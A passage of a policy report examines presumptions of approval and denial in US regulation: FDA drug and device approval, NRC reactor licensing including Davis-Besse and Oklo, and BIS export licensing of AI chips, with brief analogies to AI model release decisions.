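A trial that measures whether patients live longer can take many years, so researchers sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure they can observe much sooner, such as tumour size or the level of a virus in the blood. But a drug can improve a surrogate and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. In a later large trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

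In 1992, largely because of AIDS, the FDA created accelerated approval. A drug for a serious disease can go on sale if it improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit and the company promises a further trial to confirm that benefit. This is a conditional approval, similar to conditional registration in American pesticide law. It worked well for HIV, where drugs that lowered the amount of virus in the blood did keep people alive.

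Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, is the best-known failure. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two identical trials with about 3,300 patients in all, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Months later, with more data, the company announced that the high dose in one trial had slowed decline by 22%, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

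In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial of Biogen's drug aducanumab could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency's own statistical reviewer also opposed approval. Under the 1962 standard, the FDA should have rejected the drug. Instead, in June 2021, it switched to the accelerated route and approved the drug using amyloid removal as the surrogate, a question it had not put to the advisers. Three of them resigned. Biogen had until 2030 to finish the confirmatory trial and could meanwhile sell the drug at an initial price of $56,000 a year.

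Few patients took Aduhelm. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for it only inside clinical trials, in effect requiring the evidence that the FDA had postponed. Two House committees investigated the FDA's review and found it "rife with irregularities", including unusually close work with Biogen. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody is likely to find out whether it worked.

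Amyloid removal now looks better as a surrogate than it did in 2021. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people. But that trial didn't test Aduhelm, and its results came after the FDA had approved Aduhelm.

The politics of Aduhelm's approval were unusual, but late confirmatory trials are common. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete trials, and about a third of those 104 were past their planned completion date. Withdrawal was slow even after a trial failed. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 but stayed on the market until 2023. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and to withdraw drugs through a faster procedure.

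Regular approvals can also rely on surrogate evidence. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on such evidence, according to a study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. Regular approval does not carry the same duty as accelerated approval to confirm the benefit afterwards.

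### One trial instead of two

Since 1997, Congress has allowed the FDA to accept one good trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which can come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, from related drugs or from patient records. The agency used this option increasingly often. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drugs were most often approved on the basis of a single study.

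In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence, previously the exception, would be the agency's default. The agency would ask for a second trial when, for instance, a drug's mechanism was unclear or the first trial had measured only a surrogate endpoint. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial (one designed to support approval) at $30 million to $150 million, and argued that reviewers with one trial to read would scrutinise it more closely. They answered critics who thought the change merely formal by saying that defaults anchor people and institutions psychologically.

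Prasad and Makary accept the statistical case for two trials. If a useless drug has the conventional 2.5% chance of passing a single trial, only about 6 in 10,000 would pass two. The benefit of a second trial depends on how many of the drugs tested are useless. Suppose that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If half of the candidates work, about 3% of those that pass a single trial are useless. If only one in ten works, 20% are, and a second trial would cut this to 0.7%. But a second trial costs more money, and it also raises the share of working drugs that fail from 10% to 19%.

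On the same numbers, a drug that works is 36 times as likely to pass a trial as one that does not (90% against 2.5%), so confirmatory evidence would have to distinguish working drugs from useless ones equally well to replace the second trial fully. For imatinib, the leukaemia drug that Prasad and Makary use as their example, it probably did, since the mechanism was clear and the effect enormous. For many drugs it will not, partly because companies choose which drugs to test for their promising biology, so the useless candidates have promising biology too. Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development. If the additional candidates are weaker, the share of useless drugs entering trials will rise just as the approval process becomes less able to screen them out.

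The statute's wording has not changed. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the agency as making the former exception its default. This is erosion as this report uses the term, though defenders of the change would call it an overdue adjustment to better science. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only exceptionally compelling ones. In September 2026 their leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

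Former FDA officials also told Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that they were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Makary left in May. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that certain policies from Makary's journal articles on other subjects were not official, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. By then, FDA had given the one-trial policy a firmer basis in a June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*.

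### Priority vouchers

Under Makary, the FDA also announced vouchers in June 2025 that would cut review times from 10–12 months to 1–2 months for products serving national priorities, such as affordability and US manufacturing. The legal standard for approval stayed the same. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 drugs with vouchers and 12 approvals by November 2026, several at least eight months ahead of the usual schedule.

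Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). Others suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. Even if the standard stays the same, an official who can move one company's file to the front of the queue has something valuable to trade. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denied this. The FDA was also short of staff by then, with more than 1,000 open jobs after the mass departures of 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

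### Devices: approval by resemblance

Congress brought medical devices under similar control only in 1976, when thousands of types were already on sale. The riskiest new devices need full approval, for which the company must give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data. Most other devices that need a review go through a shorter route, named after section 510(k) of the Act, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or a different technology that is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety.

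Under the original 510(k) process, a company could start selling a device 90 days after notifying the FDA if the agency did not respond, much like the 1938 rule for drugs. In 1990, Congress required companies to wait for an FDA order clearing the device, but the agency still based its decision on a comparison with an existing device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court observed that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 hours on a 510(k) submission, and that the 510(k) process focused on equivalence rather than safety.

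The predicate may itself have come through the 510(k) route, and so may its own predicate. At each step the reviewer checks one small difference, but these differences add up. If every device in a chain were 95% as safe as the one before, the tenth descendant would be 60% as safe as the original. Many of the original devices were on sale before 1976, so nobody had reviewed them.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Surgeons had abandoned some of those devices because they failed too often. The ASR XL's maker, DePuy, sold it without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled the ASR line in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one, because too many needed a second operation. Heneghan and colleagues (2017) found that 61 surgical meshes for pelvic prolapse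 all descended from two products, one of which had been recalled in 1999. In 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining makers to stop selling mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) looked at 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which the FDA saw a risk of serious injury or death. Of the recalled devices, 71% had come through the shorter 510(k) route and 19% through full approval. But the FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and fully approves only a few dozen new ones. As defenders of the 510(k) route rightly point out, serious recalls are rare among devices cleared this way, at around one in 200.

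Under the 510(k) route, the FDA clears a new medical device if it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called its predicate. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been through a serious recall were about six times as likely to be seriously recalled themselves. A recalled device can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has formally removed it from the market. The Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked for advice, concluded in 2011 that the route could not establish safety and that Congress should replace it. The FDA and the industry disagreed, and the route remains in use. People who propose an "FDA for AI" generally have drug approval in mind, although a new version of a model resembles its predecessor much as a new device resembles its predicate.

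### The cost of delay

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 amendments. From the size of the drug market before 1962, he predicted that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law. The actual number was about 16. If the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, doctors before 1962 should often have tried new drugs and then dropped them, but Peltzman found little sign of this in sales. He concluded that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their prescription drugs.

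Some of that fall had other causes. Introductions had been declining since the late 1950s, and they also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American rules still had a large effect, roughly doubling the cost of a new drug. The evidence is less favorable to Peltzman's claim about useless drugs. The FDA's review of older products found nearly a third of them ineffective, and doctors had evidently gone on prescribing them.

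William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, named this problem the "drug lag". He showed in 1973 that Britain had received many important medicines years before the United States, including beta blockers for heart disease. Those drugs would have saved some of the American patients who died in the meantime. But the lag also spared Americans from practolol, a British beta blocker that turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew the tablets in 1975.

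The best evidence that delays in drug approval cause deaths comes from the user-fee years. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated, on extreme assumptions, that all the drugs from the period later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of 56,000 years. The second figure excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but that harm would have to be very large to reverse the result. These estimates support hiring more reviewers to read the same evidence sooner, but they do not measure the effect of companies supplying less evidence.

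The United States no longer lags behind other countries in access to new drugs. Hwang (2026), in *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials*, told Congress that 32 of the 46 novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025 had reached the United States before any other country, and that 33 had used at least one expedited programme. An agency with enough money and staff can evidently approve drugs quickly under a presumption of denial. But this comparison leaves out the drugs that no company develops because the trials cost too much, which was the larger part of Peltzman's complaint.

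Patients have made the argument more directly. In October 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded access to experimental drugs. They pointed out that someone with a year to live suffers the full harm of a refusal and may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy official would not. In the threshold formula, their loss from a wrongful refusal was close to everything they had. Accelerated approval was largely a response to them. A later group, the Abigail Alliance, claimed that dying patients had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed only the first stage of human testing. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2007, but in 2018 Congress passed a law granting much of what the group had sought.

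The usual reply is that most drugs at that stage turn out to be ineffective or too harmful, and that patients who can buy a drug have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Some of the activists came to agree. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former members of the 1988 movement, asked the FDA not to rush to approve saquinavir, a new HIV drug, before its maker had run a larger trial. By then several drugs had reached patients early, and neither patients nor doctors could tell how best to use them.

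## Nuclear reactor licensing

American law forbids running a nuclear reactor without a licence, and an applicant has to show that the reactor will be safe. This presumption of denial is formally as strict as the one for new drugs, but the regulator has applied it more strictly to proposed reactors than to existing ones. It has refused a licence to a company that had only a design, but it has rarely stopped a plant that was already running.

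### Adequate protection and reasonable assurance

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), bans possessing or using a reactor without a licence. A regulator's failure to respond never counts as permission for a new reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the licences until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

Before a reactor may operate, the NRC must find that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The agency's regulations require "reasonable assurance" of this. Adequate protection is the level of safety the reactor must reach, and reasonable assurance is how confident the NRC must be that it does.

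In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent*, NRC risk analyst Long (2003) pointed out that the agency has never put a number on adequate protection. Long inferred that the limit must allow more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), because the agency had accepted plants whose owners estimated a higher risk than that. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when seeking safety beyond that level. In terms of the threshold formula, the NRC must leave the loss from a wrongful refusal out of its decision about adequate protection.

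Operating experience alone could not prove that a reactor's accident rate is below one in 10,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years, and several have had serious accidents. Applicants therefore rely on calculations, component tests and wide safety margins, which they combine into an argument much like the safety cases that some AI developers now write.

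In a contested hearing, the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) place the burden of proof on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. Under a similar NRC rule for hearings on spent-fuel storage, the applicant explicitly bears the "risk of non-persuasion" (the burden of persuasion). Opponents must raise a specific objection to get a hearing, but they do not have to prove that the reactor is dangerous. As with other licences, the burden shifts to the agency if it orders a running plant to shut down.

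Under the original two-step procedure, a company gets a construction permit, builds the reactor and then applies for an operating licence. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for a combined licence, which settles the main safety questions before construction. Once construction ends, the company has to show that it built what the NRC approved.

### Money already spent

*Atomic Energy Law*, a law review note, recounts that in 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission gave the Power Reactor Development Company a provisional permit for a new kind of reactor at Lagoona Beach, thirty miles from Detroit. The Commission found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run there safely. It also conceded that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material.

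Several trade unions challenged the permit, arguing that the law required the full safety finding before construction. They said that once the company had spent an enormous sum, the Commission could not be trusted to ignore the money when deciding whether the reactor could operate. An appeals court set the permit aside in 1960.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The majority held that the Commission could postpone the definitive finding, partly because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve open problems during construction. The Court also said that the Commission had no authority to consider the company's investment and that the company was building at its own risk. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that a company might build a reactor and then be refused permission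 to run it, and Congress had left the bill unchanged. The Court listed the remaining safeguards: a full hazards report, an investigation and public report by an independent advisory committee, a hearing, judicial review, and a gradual increase in power with a public hearing at each step.

Justice William Douglas, dissenting with Justice Hugo Black, replied that after millions had been invested, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He argued that officials would want to salvage the investment and that no agency would want to be responsible for a white elephant.

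The majority addressed what officials may lawfully consider, but Douglas was predicting how they would behave. The threshold formula shows that his prediction could hold even if officials were unbiased. Suppose a reactor will produce electricity worth 10, costs 8 to build, and would do harm of 100 if it turned out to be unsafe. Before construction, the net benefit is 2, so an authority that balanced benefit against harm would accept up to a 2% chance that the reactor is unsafe. After construction, the 8 has been spent whatever the authority decides, so the benefit of approval is the full 10 and the same authority would accept up to a 10% chance. The threshold stays the same only under a standard that excludes cost, as adequate protection is supposed to. Frontier AI developers also spend heavily on training before anyone decides whether to release a model, so a release gate that balances costs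 and benefits would have the same problem.

The Detroit reactor did get permission to operate. On 5 October 1966 some of its fuel melted in an accident, and it never returned to regular operation, as Douglas noted in a 1974 dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. The accident does not prove that the investment swayed the Commission. In January 1984, by contrast, an NRC licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the construction work. The board approved the plant later that year, after more inspections and hearings.

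### Davis-Besse

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack grew far enough, the pressure inside could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why it was safe to wait.

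GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio. An inspection meant shutting the reactor down, and its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002. The plant's licence allowed no leakage from the nozzles. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. Someone who started with no opinion about such reactors, and treated this one as a typical member of the group, would put the chance of a leak at 7/8, or about 88%. (This is Laplace's rule of succession: after *n* cases out of *n*, the chance for the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).)

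NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. FirstEnergy then offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if needed, and to shut down by 16 February. At a staff meeting, Long and two other technical reviewers raised their hands for the order, and the managers raised theirs against it. Everyone present agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to fly off before February. The NRC accepted the offer.

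On 7 March 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid, which is in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked from cracked nozzles and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressure, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years.

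That December, the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had apparently adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would shut a plant down, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. The inspector general also found that the agency had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

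The commissioners rejected both findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), answered that an order did not require absolute proof, and that the staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out running the reactor until February. Long, who was in the room, denied agreeing to that; he had agreed only that an ejected nozzle was unlikely. Meserve added that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion.

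GAO's account supports the inspector general on the standard of proof. GAO describes a "Catch-22" in which the NRC wanted proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown, but could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down and inspecting it. In 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep. Because the NRC bore the burden of proof and the standard was certainty, an 88% chance of a leak was not enough to order a shutdown. If FirstEnergy had instead needed to give reasonable assurance that nothing was leaking, it could not have done so with the same evidence.

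Meserve was right that critics should not judge the decision by a danger nobody had identified, but unidentified dangers are one of the main reasons for a presumption of denial, since no estimate of risk can include them. Long pointed out that the risk estimate behind the decision covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles, and that the four it omitted included the one that had cracked around its circumference and the two with cavities beside them. The estimate also left out severe corrosion of the lid. FirstEnergy's information was unreliable too. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

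Long also objected to how the staff used the numbers. They had judged the extra risk from 47 more days of operation to be acceptably small. Had they applied the same method to the roughly 150 days between the NRC's request and the end of December, they would have found that the original deadline was already too late. Long also calculated that the implied safety limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would allow two of the country's 69 reactors of this type to eject a nozzle every year. An ejected nozzle had about a 0.3% chance of leading to core damage, so the average added risk would be 2/69 × 0.003, or about 0.9 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Yet NRC regulations required an "extremely low probability" of such a failure.

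The draft order was a way to obtain information, and he thought it circular to require that information as grounds for the order. This legal point was narrower than a demand to close the plant. A regulator can avoid this circularity if the licence requires the owner to inspect the plant on a fixed schedule, or to stop operating when it cannot show that a safety condition still holds.

### Missing information before and after approval

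Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied in March 2020 for a combined licence to build Aurora, a very small reactor, at a federal laboratory site in Idaho. A combined application must contain the complete design, and Oklo's did not. The NRC could have declined to start the review, but it created a special two-step review instead. The first step was meant to fill the gaps in five months.

According to the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), Oklo's application left basic questions unanswered. Oklo had not explained in enough detail how it chose the worst accident it considered credible, or why it believed Aurora needed no specially qualified safety equipment to control the reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. Oklo asked for a pause in December 2020 and sent two reports in July 2021, but these described concepts rather than the repeatable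 methods the NRC staff wanted. In January 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo applied, the NRC denied the application but left the company free to apply again.

The NRC denied Oklo a licence for Aurora without finding the reactor dangerous. Under a presumption of denial, Oklo's failure to meet the burden of production was enough. At Davis-Besse, the NRC also lacked information on the point that mattered, but the plant kept running. Who had to act explains the difference much better than the hazard does, since Aurora would have held far less radioactive material than a full-sized power station. The NRC could stop Oklo by declining to issue a licence, but to stop Davis-Besse it had to issue an order and be ready to defend it.

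Licence renewals favour existing plants too. The first licences ran for 40 years. The NRC has extended most of them by 20 years and has never refused an extension on safety grounds. Its review focuses on how the owner will manage ageing equipment and largely accepts the original design. A new reactor can't run until the NRC approves it, but an existing one can keep running under its old licence until the NRC decides, provided the owner applies at least five years before that licence expires. One of the Indian Point reactors, north of New York City, reached the end of its 40-year licence in September 2013 and ran for another five years before the NRC renewed it.

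The process has an effect even without refusals, because some owners drop out. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts was due to be one of the first plants to seek renewal, but its owners closed it for good in 1992 after NRC staff questioned the strength of its reactor vessel.

### Did strict licensing cost lives?

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission point to the drop in new reactors. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 blamed the agency and suggested that charging applicants by the hour led it to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development", the trade magazine POWER reported.

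Coal and gas supplied much of the electricity that more reactors could have provided. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, and that nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at those rates, replacing coal with one would save about 200 lives annually. The figure would be much lower if the reactor replaced gas or cleaner coal plants. Still, wrongful refusals lead to such deaths, and the adequate protection standard does not count them.

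The number of reactors that licensing prevented is much less certain. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Many cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast and interest rates rose. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation also contributed to the indirect costs, since some of the extra supervision was a response to it.

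More recent projects are easier to interpret. The NRC approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. Weeks after approving Vogtle, the NRC approved two reactors in South Carolina, which their owners abandoned in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Several other companies received combined licences and never started building. None of these projects was delayed or cancelled because the NRC refused a licence. Critics can reply that slow and expensive reviews discourage companies from proposing new designs at all, and that these missing applications, like the missing drugs in Peltzman's study, leave no record. On this evidence, licensing made reactors more expensive, but faster reviews alone would not have led to many more being built.

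### Deadlines without a silence rule

Congress acted first with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. The act also cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors and set a 25-month licensing schedule for some new reactors at existing sites.

Executive Order 14300 went further, ordering a complete revision of the NRC's rules within 18 months. The revised rules must set deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) described the aim as "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy". That aim is hard to reconcile with the 1987 ruling that cost may not affect adequate protection.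 An executive order cannot change the Atomic Energy Act, and the law firm Winston & Strawn's overview, *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), notes that the new rules and licensing decisions must stay within existing statutes.

If the NRC misses the 18-month deadline, the reactor remains unlicensed. The applicant could sue over the delay, but a court would normally order the agency to decide, not to approve. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* penalizes a missed deadline by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover. The cap matters because the agency is funded mainly by fees, which covered $546 million of its $626 million budget in 2004.

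As the deadline approaches, officials with an incomplete file can approve the reactor, refuse it or finish late at the agency's expense. A refusal meets the deadline, as it does under the review targets for drugs. If an 18-month limit had applied to Oklo, the NRC would have had to decide about four months sooner, but it could still have refused. A deadline without a silence rule therefore makes unfinished reviews expensive but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. Its effect on safety depends on which decision officials expect to cause them less trouble. The order directs the agency to promote the spread of nuclear power, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Under those conditions, a deadline is more likely to push doubtful applications towards approval than refusal.

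A review can be faster without being less strict. In December 2025, NRC staff finished the safety review of the construction permit application for TerraPower's Wyoming reactor, about 18 months after accepting it and well ahead of schedule. But TerraPower had spent years discussing its design with the NRC before applying, while Oklo had done little of this.

The NRC has also been changing its procedures. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. In *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026), the agency announced new hearing schedules that aim to finish most cases in about a year. Hearings will start once the NRC admits an objection, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. This saves months, but opponents may have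 to argue before seeing the staff's conclusions. In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent advisory committee to novel designs and significant safety issues, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Applicants must meet the same standard as before. However, when the Supreme Court dismissed the fear in 1961 that money already spent would determine the outcome, it relied partly on two safeguards, the committee's investigation and the public hearing. Narrowing them makes that fear harder to dismiss, particularly for companies that still choose the two-step route.

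Some reactors can now start outside the NRC's process. The Department of Energy can authorise test reactors itself, and a companion order, which the American Public Power Association described, directed it to do so faster. In August 2025 the department chose Oklo as one of the companies for its pilot programme. Under an NRC rule completed in October 2026, a company can support a commercial application with analyses and test data from a reactor that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that applicants must still show that they comply with NRC requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

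The rule lightens the burden of production but does not change the burden of persuasion. This is a sensible use of evidence if reviewers carefully check how the commercial reactor differs from the one already authorised, since a working reactor reveals things that calculations miss. If they treat the earlier authorisation as settling most questions, they could end up approving commercial reactors because they resemble earlier ones, which is how most medical devices are approved. A short demonstration will also mainly reveal faults that appear early, whereas the corrosion at Davis-Besse had probably been going on for several years before anyone found it.

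## Export licences and the sale of AI chips to China

American companies need no licence for most of what they sell abroad. In 2020 the United States exported about $125 billion of goods to China, and less than half a percent of that, by value, required one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires a licence only for certain items, destinations, users and uses. A company that needs one may not ship until BIS grants it, just as a drug maker may not sell a drug until the FDA approves it. But the danger of an export comes from who ends up with the product and what they do with it, and laboratory tests cannot establish either.

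### Three review policies

The regulations state a review policy for each kind of controlled export: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application with no presumption either way. The October 2023 rules on AI chips, for example, set a presumption of approval for sales to much of the Middle East and a presumption of denial for sales to China.

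A new drug or reactor stays unapproved if officials do nothing or if the evidence is inconclusive. With exports, these two situations can have different results. If BIS does nothing, the goods can't be exported, whatever the review policy. The policy matters only when officials have looked at the evidence and it doesn't settle the question. Case-by-case review doesn't determine the outcome then, because it gives the burden of persuasion to neither side and sets no standard of proof. Officials can therefore become stricter or more lenient from one month to the next without breaking or changing any rule.

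### An application step by step

*Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation on processing applications, sets the timetable. The timetable starts when BIS registers a complete application.

| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS, which can approve, announce that it intends to deny, or refer the file | 9 | |
| Review by other departments | Defense, Energy and State each make a recommendation | 30 | |
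| Operating Committee, if they disagree | The chair | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |

The stages add up to 90 days, and BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within that time. A decision can take much longer, because the count pauses while the applicant answers questions, while officials check the buyer, and while foreign governments give assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. If BIS misses the deadline, the applicant still has no licence. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at the agency.

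The silence rule applies to the other departments. A department that makes no recommendation within 30 days "shall be deemed to have no objection" to whatever BIS decides. The same happens if it recommends denial without citing a legal basis, though it can recommend approval without giving reasons. An older statute, reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), favoured exporters more. It gave departments 20 days, unless they asked for more time, and treated any that missed the deadline as having no objection to *approval*. Under the current wording, BIS can still refuse a licence when the other departments are silent, so the decision is left to the Commerce Department, which also has the job of promoting American trade.

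A department that objects to a licensing decision must appeal at each stage to keep contesting it. The chair of the Operating Committee considers the departments' recommendations but does not have to follow the majority. A department has five days to appeal the chair's decision in writing, and the appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. The department's head must sign the next two appeals. If nobody appeals in time, the latest decision stands, whether it was to approve or to deny.

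Once BIS has announced that it intends to deny a licence, denial is the default. The company has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final unless BIS tells the company by the 45th day that the decision has changed. The company can then appeal within Commerce to the under secretary who runs BIS.

A company that is refused an export licence can rarely challenge the decision in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review and its rule that the proponent of an order bears the burden of proof. Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but such claims are hard to win. In 2022, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Commerce Department's blacklisting of a Chinese textile company that had brought such a claim.

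Congress has more access to licensing information than the courts do. The 2018 act requires Commerce to provide it when the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee asks. The Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks explained this requirement when he and Senator Elizabeth Warren requested files on AI chips. Most of the public data on licences for Chinese companies comes from such requests.

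### Letters to a single company

BIS can also require a licence for goods that previously needed none by sending the seller a letter. Exporters call these "is informed" letters, after the regulations' wording. BIS has to state that the exports carry an unacceptable risk of, for instance, military use, but it need not publish the letter or hear from the company first. It may give notice orally if a written version follows within two working days.

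In September 2020 BIS used such letters to tell suppliers of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, that some of their sales now required licences. In August 2022 it wrote to Nvidia about the A100 and H100, then its best AI chips, roughly six weeks before publishing general rules. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was likewise an export restriction addressed to one company.

These letters let the government reverse a default within hours. A company that could export freely needs permission before exporting once it receives a letter, and it has little prospect of challenging the change in court. The speed is useful if a dangerous shipment is about to leave. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling until it gets its own letter or BIS publishes a rule.

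### Huawei, SMIC and the presumption of denial

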